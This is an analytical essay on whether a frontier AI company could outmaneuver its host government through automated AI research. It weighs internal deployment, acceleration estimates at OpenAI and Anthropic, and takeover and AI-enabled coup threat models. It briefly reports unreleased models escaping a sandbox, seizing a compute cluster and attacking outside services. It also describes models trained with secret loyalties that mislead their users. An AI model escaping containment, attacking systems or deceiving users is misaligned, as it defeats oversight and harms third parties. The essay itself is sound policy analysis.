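# Could a frontier AI company outmaneuver its own government?

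## A frontier lab, its host government and automated AI research

A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the world's most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and China has several of its own. A lab's host government is the state where the company is based and whose law binds it. This is the United States for OpenAI and Anthropic, and China for DeepSeek. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and its parent company in California, so both the British and US governments can claim authority over it. States have long dealt with powerful companies, and their usual tools, such as taxes and antitrust suits, work on AI companies too. But labs have begun to delegate the work of building AI to AI, which is why people now ask whether a lab could outmaneuver its government.

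In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, examined the letter's reasoning and listed the concentration of power among the risks, though the letter was not specifically about corporate power. If research at a leading lab speeds up, its internal models may get further ahead of the models available to everyone else, which could give the company great economic power or an advantage in cyber operations and persuasion. IFP calls these risks speculative but plausible enough to prepare for.

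### What a lab needs

An AI model is a large file of numbers called weights. To train it, a lab runs enormous amounts of text through it, repeatedly measuring how badly it predicts the next piece and adjusting the weights slightly. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the lab gives the model tasks such as writing a program and adjusts the weights to favor whatever scored well. Training runs on tens of thousands of specialized chips or more, wired together in data centers, the largest of which draw as much electricity as a city. Running the finished model, called inference, takes the same kind of chip. A lab has to split its total processing capacity, called compute, between training, experiments and customers.

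Weights are easy to copy: they fit on ordinary disks. A data center takes a year or more to build and cannot go anywhere.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of a lab's staff into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a post of September 6, 2026, describes the same work as a chain in which people design an improvement, write tests to judge it, build the machinery to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behavior during training, and fit the successful idea into the main model. A failure at any step can hold up all the others.

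Only a few companies can raise enough money to cover the combined cost of chips, power and salaries. Even those companies cannot get everything they need at once. Anthropic names chip fabrication, the growth of the electricity grid and the bandwidth of connections as possible limits on the pace of progress. A government can also use the first two to exert control over a lab.

### Models that stay inside the company

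A lab has its new model before anyone else and can use it well before selling access. Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues (2025) expected the most advanced future systems to be used first inside the labs that develop them, and wrote that internal deployment appeared to lack governance.

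The version of a model that a lab's staff use may differ a good deal from the public one. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), labs often keep "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for research. An internal research system might also be able to execute code on the company's servers and modify its production systems, which a public chatbot cannot do.

A lab's AI models can affect outsiders even before they are released. According to IFP, in July 2026 several instances of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for tests), took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI shut down part of its training system on July 20 and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to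 deploy.

Laws built around products are poorly suited to AI that a company uses internally. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers such use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* concludes that it probably does, because the Act includes systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", with a narrow exception for systems that serve only scientific research. The same paper finds a wider gap in an American bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, under which enforcement begins when a company releases a system. Regulators could request code, data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to investigate, and a purely internal system would not alert them.

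### How much AI research AI now does

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to design, train and test better AI systems. Its most extreme form is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Anthropic writes that it has not reached that point and that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. According to IFP, leaders at both OpenAI and Anthropic have predicted full automation of AI research by around 2028.

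In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached an intermediate goal, an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company sorted its researchers' use of agents (models that work through a task by themselves, running code and using tools) into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. Use grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

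A second *Research acceleration* report (2026) followed on November 18, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its main figures. OpenAI estimated how long each task would take a person and how often coding agents finished it without human help. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The kind of task mattered even more than its length. Between August 1 and October 18, the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models and serves them to users.

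OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so part of the rise could come from people learning which tasks suit an agent. The spread between 79% and 25% also affects the overall pace of research, because OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to fill more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck as agents take over the easier ones. Compute may also become a tighter constraint. A lab whose agents do half its tasks therefore does not necessarily move twice as fast.

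Still, the researchers value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Each day, agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher, on average. At list prices, the median researcher's daily use cost $2,400 in October, and EconoTimes puts the figure at $23,000 for a researcher at the 90th percentile. The people OpenAI interviewed complained of the agents' poor research judgment and "AI slop". They credited humans with the sampled ideas behind one model, GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. If that is right, the agents have begun to contribute ideas, the part of the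 work that people had expected to keep longest.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where the compute goes. On the first measure, Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reports that Claude at least collaborated on over 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic drew its list of jobs from about 15,000 tasks in its internal records, and Claude itself did much of the rating, which is a reason to treat the 26% with caution. The figure is also not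 comparable with OpenAI's 46%, because it is a share of all the work, while OpenAI's is a success rate on tasks that people chose to delegate.

Neither figure measures speed. The best outside evidence on speed is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR. It put progress on well-defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, according to The Rundown AI. The assessment rests largely on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

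Much of the expectation that superhuman AI is imminent is based on charts of the length of tasks that models can complete on benchmarks. The writer Ramez Naam disputes this evidence. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolations of those charts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For September 2026, the extrapolation gave tasks of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. This is 133 times the figure for real work at OpenAI, which implies about 12 minutes for the real work. Benchmarks tend to use tasks whose answers a machine can check, and Naam argues that real research is far messier.

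The comparison is a good reason not to assume that a lab can leave a model alone for a day just because the model can do a day's work. It gives less reason to think that automation doesn't matter, because an 80% success rate is a strict bar. A lab that can run many attempts and keep the ones that pass its tests may gain a great deal from agents that fail half the time. It gains less where checking the result takes a person as long as doing the job. In late 2026, then, AI carries out much of the labor of AI research, while people still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

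### What a state's power over a company rests on

The usual starting point is the definition of a state that the German sociologist Max Weber gave in a lecture to students in Munich in January 1919. He defined it as the human community that successfully claims the monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a given territory. Anyone else's use of force is legitimate only if the state permits it. A security guard at a data center, for example, may restrain an intruder only because the law allows it, and only as far as it allows. Weber did not mean that nobody else ever uses force, or that the state always uses it justly.

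Territory matters because a company's buildings, machines and staff have to be somewhere, and wherever they are, some state's officers can walk in. Law creates the company as well as restricting it. A company can own its chips, hold its weights as trade secrets, enforce its contracts and keep money in a bank because courts will back those claims, and a court can also freeze its account or appoint someone else to run it. States back the law with force but seldom have to use it, because most companies know they would lose and obey an order long before anyone sends the police.

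The word "successfully" in Weber's definition is the most relevant to AI companies, because a state's claim to the monopoly can fail. Weber was speaking in the middle of a revolution, and a few months later Munich was briefly the capital of a soviet republic that contested control of Bavaria. A state keeps its power only as long as its officials carry out orders and most people expect them to.

In the extreme case of failure, a company would gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages great enough to let it dominate the world. In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on AI that far exceeds human ability, Bostrom asked whether a single AI project could get far enough ahead of its rivals to gain one. His answer depended largely on how fast the leading system would improve compared with how long rivals would need to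 catch up. A company with such an advantage would by definition have broken every government's monopoly on force, including that of its own government. But a company could frustrate its own government on something important, and for a long time, with far less power.

Those who think a company could outmaneuver its host government argue that a lab whose AI does its research may pull ahead without the government noticing, and then get strategic, legal and persuasive help from that AI that no official can match. By the time the government notices and decides how to respond, the company may have shaped the rules in its own favor or made changes that are too difficult to reverse.

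Those who think a frontier lab could not outmaneuver its government argue that its buildings, chips, power lines, bank accounts and people are all within reach of the police and the courts. A smarter AI would not let the lab move its data centers abroad, and a state determined to stop a domestic firm can cut its power or arrest its managers, however good the firm's AI is.

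## What it would mean to outmaneuver a government

A company outmaneuvers its host government when it secures an outcome that the government could and would have prevented, had the company not kept it from finding out in time, misled it, or left it unable to act. Companies also often get their way with governments by asking, suing or waiting, but most of that is ordinary politics rather than outmaneuvering.

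Power is broader than outmaneuvering. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, draws on Weber to define it as an actor's ability to "secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others". A company that beats a ministry in open court has power in this sense but has not outmaneuvered the ministry.

The government's power has to be measured before the company acts. Otherwise a company that disabled the state's defenses would not count as outmaneuvering it, because the state would have no power left. The government's will is partly hypothetical, because officials who have never heard of a model have no view of it. Their will has to be judged by what they would have done if they had known what the company knew, and people will often disagree about that. The company's own conduct must also be part of the cause. If officials fail to act because they never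 read an accurate report they were given, the company has been lucky but has not outmaneuvered them.

A government's constituent bodies also disagree with each other, so the most sensible reading of its "will" is the decision its lawful procedures would produce if the facts were known. A president who helps a company get around Congress is therefore helping it outmaneuver the rest of the government. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026), describes an alliance between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company as one of the two most likely ways for a tiny group to take control of humanity's future.

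### Five degrees

The mildest form of outmaneuvering is delay, where the company gains time but the government gets its way in the end. Every appeal takes time, so delay counts only if the company uses it to get something the government meant to prevent. For example, a lab might deliberately hand over documents slowly and finish a training run while officials wait.

A company that can write its own rules is better off than one that has to evade them. It can do this by misinforming a legislature or agency, which then adopts the company's preferred text. The result is regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Capture can also happen with the government's full knowledge, in which case the public may have a grievance but the company hasn't outmaneuvered the government.

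An accomplished fact is a change that one side makes before the other can respond, and that is hard to undo. If a lab has already sent copies of its weights to several countries, its government can fine the lab or jail its managers but cannot get the copies back.

A state is dependent on a company when it can't do essential work without that company's AI. Officials keep all their legal powers, but using them against the company would do the state too much harm. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) describes an extreme version in which one company's AI is so far ahead that nothing else can defend against it, so the police and the military have to rely on that company for protection. Stead and Hobbs note that a society can also become dependent because the alternatives have disappeared.

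The last degree is overpowering the state, where the company could withstand even the government's use of force. By ordinary measures, companies are far from this. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP. Cotra worries that a company with exclusive access to a vast amount of superintelligent labor could quickly develop weapons that threaten the US military. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP), Davidson, who studies the risk of people using AI to seize power, says he knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to stage a coup. He says this is because weapons need soldiers, who are committed to the rule of law, and because a country buys from several suppliers, which would all have to collude. He thinks autonomous weapons could remove the first obstacle, and a market with only one to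 three leading AI companies could remove the second.

A company need not go through these degrees in order. It could make a government dependent on it without ever having misled a legislator.

Ordinary lobbying can look like the second degree, but officials can check what the lobbyist tells them and hear from the other side. Lobbying becomes outmaneuvering when the argument would fail if officials knew something the company knows. A lawsuit may delay or strike down a rule, but the court is part of the state, so a company that wins hasn't outmaneuvered the government unless it misled the court with false evidence.

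A coup changes who governs. Davidson describes a military coup as an abrupt and illegal transfer of power, and an executive coup as a head of state gradually removing the checks on their own power. In the first four degrees, by contrast, the same officials stay in office, and the company may not have broken any law. These degrees can still be harmful. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which publishes research on careers and global problems, Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought discusses the possibility of a handful of people gaining de facto control of the political decisions that matter, and this would not require an armed takeover.

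### Apple and the FBI

Apple's refusal to unlock an iPhone in 2016 is a well-known case of a technology company defying its government. On December 2, 2015, a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, killed 14 people. The next day, the FBI seized the iPhone of Syed Rizwan Farook, one of the attackers, but could not unlock it, and ten wrong passcode guesses could have erased its data. On February 16, 2016, prosecutors obtained a court order against Apple, which had no part in the proceedings. The judge wanted Apple to write a new version of the phone's operating system that would let the FBI's computers guess the passcode quickly without locking the phone, according to The Intercept's *Apple Slams Order to Hack a Killer’s iPhone, Inflaming Encryption Debate* (2016).

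Apple had five days to respond and refused publicly within hours. In *A Message to Our Customers* (2016), Apple said it had already given the FBI the data it held and made its engineers available. It considered the new software too dangerous to create, because the same technique would work on any number of other phones. It also objected that the FBI was relying on the All Writs Act of 1789 instead of asking Congress for a new law.

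No court settled the question. An outside vendor showed FBI leaders a way into the phone on March 20 (U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements Concerning its Capabilities*, 2018), and by March 28 the FBI had the data. The U.S. Attorney gave the FBI's access to the data as the only reason for ending the case (U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California, *Statement of United States Attorney Eileen M. Decker on Government Request*, 2016), and the court cancelled the demand on Apple (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order*, 2016). The phone contained only information about Farook's work and nothing about the plot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter’s iPhone was delayed by poor FBI* (2018).

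Apple did not outmaneuver the government. Some officials badly wanted Apple to write the software, and it never had to. But officials knew from the first day what Apple was refusing to do and why, and the government dropped the case after getting what it had gone to court for. If Apple had falsely told the FBI that nobody could write such software, and the FBI had given up because it believed this, Apple would have outmaneuvered the government.

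The Inspector General also found that the FBI had a poor understanding of its own options. The cryptographic unit working on the phone apparently never consulted the chief of another unit, who knew that a vendor was almost 90% of the way to a solution. That chief began contacting vendors only after a managers' meeting on February 11, five days before prosecutors went to court. He said the vendor then moved the project to the front of its queue, although the FBI later disputed that the vendor's work had been delayed.

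People within the FBI also wanted different things. The head of the cryptographic unit told investigators he was frustrated that the case against Apple could no longer go forward. Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, said the bureau had seen the phone as the "poster child" for its wider struggle over encryption. She suspected the unit head had kept quiet about a solution to get a favorable ruling, but the inquiry found no evidence that anyone had hidden an existing capability. A government this divided may respond much more slowly than its legal powers allow, and a company could take advantage of that without using AI.

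### Consent, silence and good advice

Suppose a lab campaigns openly against a law that would require licenses for AI models, and voters agree and elect a legislature that rejects the law. The lab has not outmaneuvered the government, even if the decision turns out badly, because the legislature could have required licenses and chose not to. It would be different if the voters had relied on the lab's account of what its models can do and the lab had knowingly understated their abilities.

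On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. This may well be a bad way to regulate AI, but the president's signature suggests that he did not want to prevent it. The commitment would therefore count as outmaneuvering only if the companies had hidden something that would have changed his mind.

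A lab that lawfully says nothing about an unreleased model is a harder case. Many legal duties begin only when a company releases a product, and Cotra points out that a company could keep its most advanced AI internal. Concealment means keeping the government from learning what the company's AI can do, by silence, redaction, understatement or falsehood, so even legal silence can be concealment. It becomes outmaneuvering once the company uses it to secure something the government would have blocked. That will probably never happen if the hidden model is only slightly better at writing code. But if the model can break into military networks and the lab uses this to gain a hold over the government, the lab has outmaneuvered the government, even if no law required it to report the model. Calling this outmaneuvering does not imply blame, and a legislature that never required labs to report such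 models may deserve more blame than the lab.

The last hard case is a government that agrees to a deal because both sides had good AI advice. If the advice was sound and officials could check it, this is a successful negotiation, even if the company gains more from it. A problem arises if the government's adviser is the company's own model, which could have a secret loyalty (a hidden disposition, trained into the model, to serve one person or company against its apparent user). The government could then be misled without any human lying to it. Officials could ask a rival lab's model for a second opinion, but that would help only if the rival's model was about as capable.

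### The argument that a company could do it

The case for the company has five premises:

1. **Exclusive lead.** Automated AI research gives one lab a large capability advantage that neither its rivals nor the government can match or buy.
2. **Concealment.** The lab can keep the government from learning what its AI can do until it is too late.
3. **Superior advice.** The lab's AI gives it better strategic, legal and persuasive help than the government can get.
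4. **Speed.** The lab can act within the government's response time, which is the time a government needs to notice a threat, decide what to do and carry it out.
5. **Lasting advantage.** What the lab gains in that time survives the government's response.

If all five are true, a lab could secure outcomes that its government would have prevented.

A company's ability to get better advice than the government largely depends on having a more capable model than any rival lab. If the government can buy an equally capable model from a rival, it can get equally good advice, provided that officials use it. Even a company with a lead may not get better advice of every kind. Davidson expects AI to become good at persuasion before strategic planning, because training data contains countless conversations that show what persuades people, but much less direct feedback on whether a political plan worked.

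Better advice might also deter a company from trying. Davidson thinks that for much of a period of very rapid AI progress, an AI that analyzed a company's plan to build secret loyalties into its AI systems might conclude that the company would probably get caught.

Concealment and speed are independent, and a company may need only one of them to outmaneuver its government. It can move slowly if it hides what it is doing well enough, or act openly if it moves faster than officials can respond. The government can respond in time only if the company has neither advantage.

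Whether the company's advantage lasts depends mainly on how it has used its time. A government can cancel a contract, but it can't take back model weights that a foreign power has already received. If the advantage doesn't last, the company gains only a delay. If the company has no exclusive lead, it can still lobby for favorable rules, as companies did long before AI, but the argument is no longer specific to AI companies.

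### The argument that the state would stop it

The case for the state has four premises:

1. **Physical inputs.** A lab cannot run its AI without chips, electricity, buildings, money and staff.
2. **Control.** The state has enough coercive leverage to stop the lab. Coercive leverage is the ability to compel a company by force, law or denial of inputs.
3. **Notice.** The state would learn of the threat while it could still use that leverage.
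4. **Action.** Having learned of the threat, the state would use it.

If all four are true, a lab cannot outmaneuver its government on anything the government cares enough about to use force.

This argument fails if any of its four premises is false. If each had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be only about 66%. But the premises are connected, because a government that notices late has more to lose by acting and so is less likely to act. A government that depends on the lab's AI for its defense may notice in time and still do nothing.

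Whether the state controls the lab's inputs depends mostly on geography and law, which the lab's AI can do little to change quickly. Some inputs are chokepoints, which a company cannot do without and the state can cut off. According to Stead and Hobbs, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, so a government may be able to stop a lab by giving orders to the company that hosts it. Stead and Hobbs also put the Taiwanese company TSMC's share of the most advanced semiconductors at around 90%. The US government does not rule Taiwan, but it can still seize chips that are already in American data centers. It would lose that control if the company could defend the data centers by force, so Cotra's scenario of secretly developed weapons directly challenges the case for the state.

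The US government has shown that it will sometimes act. Aldane reports in *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* that Anthropic disabled access to its latest Mythos and Fable models on the Trump administration's orders. This is good evidence for the action premise but much weaker evidence for the notice premise, because the government already knew about these models.

nonplus relies on both premises to estimate the risk. The overall estimate is a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, but routes involving the leader of an AI company make up only about 8 percentage points of that. The main reason is that the company's home government could watch its power grow and would be able to step in. The figures are partly gut estimates, and they assume that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what the people in control of it intend. They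 also concern an outcome at least as extreme as overpowering a state. A person could accept the 8% and still think it likely that a lab will delay its government or write its own rules.

Someone who thinks an AI company could outmaneuver its government can still accept that the company needs chips and electricity, and that the police could shut it down tomorrow. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the government would find out in time, whether it would then be willing to act, and whether acting would undo what the company had done.

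Both arguments could also fail at once. If rival labs kept pace, no company would have an exclusive lead, but the government might still be too divided to stop any of them. The two sides also have different burdens of proof. One clear exception would refute the claim that a state can stop any domestic firm. Failed attempts, however many, would not disprove that a company could outmaneuver its government, so that claim is easier to defend. It is also less informative, unless its supporters can say how likely success is and which of the five degrees they mean.

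## How automated research could give one company an exclusive lead

Cotra wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other in capability for the last couple of years. With a lead that small, officials who can't get the best model today can buy one about as good from a rival a few months later. The case for an exclusive lead depends on how much a lab could do in those few months once AI speeds up its research.

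### How a short lead becomes a large gap

Suppose that research becomes ten times faster once a lab's AI reaches a certain level, and that lab A reaches this level in January and lab B in April. In those three months, lab A makes as much progress as it would once have made in thirty, so in April lab B is behind by thirty months of progress at the earlier pace. Lab B then works at the new speed too, which stops the gap from growing but doesn't close it. The gap equals the lead in calendar time multiplied by the speedup, so if research only doubled in speed, the same three-month lead would be worth six months of progress at the earlier pace.

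METR's work on task length gives a rough idea of what such a gap means in practice. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks now double about every 3.6 months. The table uses this as the ordinary pace and shows how much longer the leader's time horizon would be than that of a rival three months behind.

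| Speed of research | Three-month lead, in months of ordinary progress | Length of the leader's tasks relative to the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 1.8 times |
| Double | 6 | 3.2 times |
| Triple | 9 | 5.7 times |
| Ten times | 30 | about 320 times |

The last row is only an illustration. Nobody has measured anything like a 320-fold difference between two competing labs, and the 3.6 months may already include some speedup from AI.

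The calculation also assumes that research settles at one new speed. If better AI keeps making research faster, the gap in progress keeps growing even though lab B is never more than three months behind. If lab A hits a limit and slows to the old pace, lab B follows the same path and is eventually only three months of ordinary progress behind again. A company with a very large lead may therefore have only a short time to use it.

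### The argument from exclusive access

Cotra applies this reasoning to "AI research parity", roughly the point when AI is as good at AI research as human researchers. A company a few months ahead at that point would have a good chance of quickly building AI vastly more powerful than its competitors'. That could lead to the dependence and the secret weapons programs described earlier.

Automated research could give one company an exclusive lead only if the company stays ahead until research parity, better AI and faster research strongly reinforce each other, and rivals fail to copy what the company has found. Cotra says the outcome depends heavily on takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. With a slow takeoff, a lead of a few months would remain about as unimportant as it is now.

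Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, made a similar argument a year earlier and focused more on who inside the company gets to use the AI. Rising costs or government centralization could reduce the already small number of frontier labs. Once AI surpasses human experts at AI research, the leading project could improve its algorithms much faster than its rivals. Its executives might then demand exclusive access to the newest systems, citing security or productivity. In the extreme case, one person would have millions of superintelligent systems helping them seize power.

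According to one estimate, if an AI system needed only as much computation as a human brain, companies could probably run millions or billions of copies by 2030. Each copy might do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. Forethought stresses that such AI would be far more capable than anything that existed in 2025.

Executives could plausibly keep a model from their own colleagues, since a lab's staff already use models that the public doesn't have. But that alone would not let them outmaneuver a government. A company has an exclusive lead only if officials can't get comparable AI elsewhere, though Forethought sees a serious risk of coups even when several companies are similarly capable.

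### How much research has sped up at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside study of whether the feedback has begun. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free.

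METR tracked progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In other words, Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story. The estimate depends a good deal on the method of analysis, and other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

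METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It is much less sure of this estimate than of the acceleration itself, and Anthropic redacted its reasoning. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company would reach it when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it might reach this threshold imminently. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks the company has already reached it.

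The acceleration is smaller when METR includes models from all developers, at 1.4 times the earlier rate. METR suggests the difference may arise because the scores of Anthropic's older models were too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposes a third explanation, that Anthropic may have benefited from reasoning models a year later than OpenAI did. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced them, when coding agents were not yet good enough to explain the change. Anthropic's progress sped up similarly only in late 2025. Epoch AI, a research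 organization that maintains the original index, also dates an acceleration across the industry to the arrival of reasoning models, although one of its four measures shows no acceleration.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, brought a large jump in capability. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company's statement that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI. Anthropic kept the details secret because the research was sensitive. A lab could therefore get well ahead of its rivals without much help from AI if its researchers made a discovery and the lab kept it secret.

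Unreleased models also affect the estimate. When they are included, the data do not fit the view that Mythos was a single step up and that the pace had otherwise not changed. Someone who looked only at public models could argue for that view, as Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Overall, this is good evidence that Anthropic's progress on benchmarks sped up, but weaker evidence that AI caused most of the speedup. Even if METR is right on both points, a three-month lead at double the speed equals only six months of progress at the earlier pace. That would be a valuable commercial advantage, but far short of AI that nobody else can defend against. The argument for an exclusive lead depends on the acceleration continuing.

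### Whether chips would hold research back

The acceleration in AI progress may continue. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers must already be working much more than twice as fast. Models improve because labs train them with more compute and because researchers find algorithms that use compute more efficiently. Growth in training compute did not speed up, so better algorithms must explain the whole acceleration. If they used to supply half of all progress, they must now arrive three times as fast for total progress to double in speed. Cotra estimates that the speedup is probably 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because METR's estimates are uncertain.

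Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so doubling their labor does not double their discoveries. Cotra uses a simple model in which labor and experiment compute matter equally, so discoveries grow with the square root of labor if compute is fixed. In this model, making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labor. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the higher speed, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times the labor. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

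Estimates from earlier in 2026 were much lower. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guessed in the spring that AI had made Anthropic's research labor about 1.55 times as fast. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If the code was of equal quality, the speedup from coding agents was above two in every model Kwa tried. Some of the rise since then must come from better AI, but the methods also differ, and staff are poor judges of their own productivity.

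In the square-root model, with no extra compute for experiments, making discoveries ten times as fast, as in the earlier example, would take a hundred times the labor, compared with four times for a doubling. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that gives labor slightly more weight (an exponent of 0.55 instead of 0.5), but a tenfold speedup would still require about 66 times the labor. Redwood Research estimated that four times the labor would make overall AI progress only 1.75 times as fast.

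Tadepalli also questions how much of the acceleration is due to AI. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but Anthropic would have had good reason to give its faster researchers more compute for experiments. If that compute grew in proportion to the researchers' speed, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Much of any further acceleration would then depend on getting more chips, which a lab cannot make itself, however good its AI is.

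METR, however, found no bottleneck holding Anthropic back, although Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. Forecasters have also tended to underestimate how much automation would speed up research. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a feedback loop in which more capable models supply more research labor, which increases the total research effort and so produces more capable models. Progress keeps accelerating only if this loop is strong enough without extra compute. Davidson thinks the doubling at Anthropic refutes the strictest view, that research can go no faster than its slowest-growing input allows. But he finds it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later, and says the outcome could go either way. If the loop is too weak, he expects full automation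 to make progress two to three times as fast. A three-month lead would then equal six to nine months of ordinary progress.

I think this is the most important disagreement about the first premise.

 

A gap of six to nine months would probably leave the government with adequate alternatives, and a gap of thirty months might not.

### Rivals, leaks and copying

Rivals will automate their research too, but this alone does not prevent a large gap. In the example at the start, lab B speeds up as much as lab A and still stays behind by thirty months of ordinary progress. To narrow the gap, a rival has to shorten the lead in calendar time.

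The leader may help its rivals by selling its models. *My picture of the present in AI* says Anthropic's public models may speed up engineering more than OpenAI's internal ones do, in which case Anthropic's customers would benefit more from AI than OpenAI's own staff. Most people at Google DeepMind may also be using Anthropic's models, as part of a deal over compute. Companies have also lost leads before. If nostalgebraist is right about reasoning models, OpenAI's lead lasted about a year before Anthropic caught up.

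Automated research could speed up the leading lab more than its rivals. If one lab worked at 1.9 times the ordinary pace and another didn't speed up at all, the second would fall behind by almost eleven months of ordinary progress every year. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so we can't tell from it whether the gap between labs is growing.

Secrets are hard to keep in an industry where people change jobs. Anthropic evidently worries about this, since it told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If a few pages of a public report could help competitors, a departing researcher could presumably help them much more.

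Copying takes time, however, and the same delay leaves a rival further behind as research speeds up. Suppose a rival needs one month to learn of an idea and build it into a model. A leader working at ten times the ordinary speed would make ten months' worth of ordinary progress in that month. Stolen weights would close the gap at once, but only for a thief with enough chips to run the model, and only until the leader finished the next one. Automation could also make leaks rarer, because fewer people would need to know how the newest model works.

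### Buying from a competitor

A government that can buy frontier AI doesn't have to build it. Forethought advises governments to get their military AI from several independent providers, so that no single company's systems are indispensable. The protection this gives depends on how far the second-best provider is behind the best.

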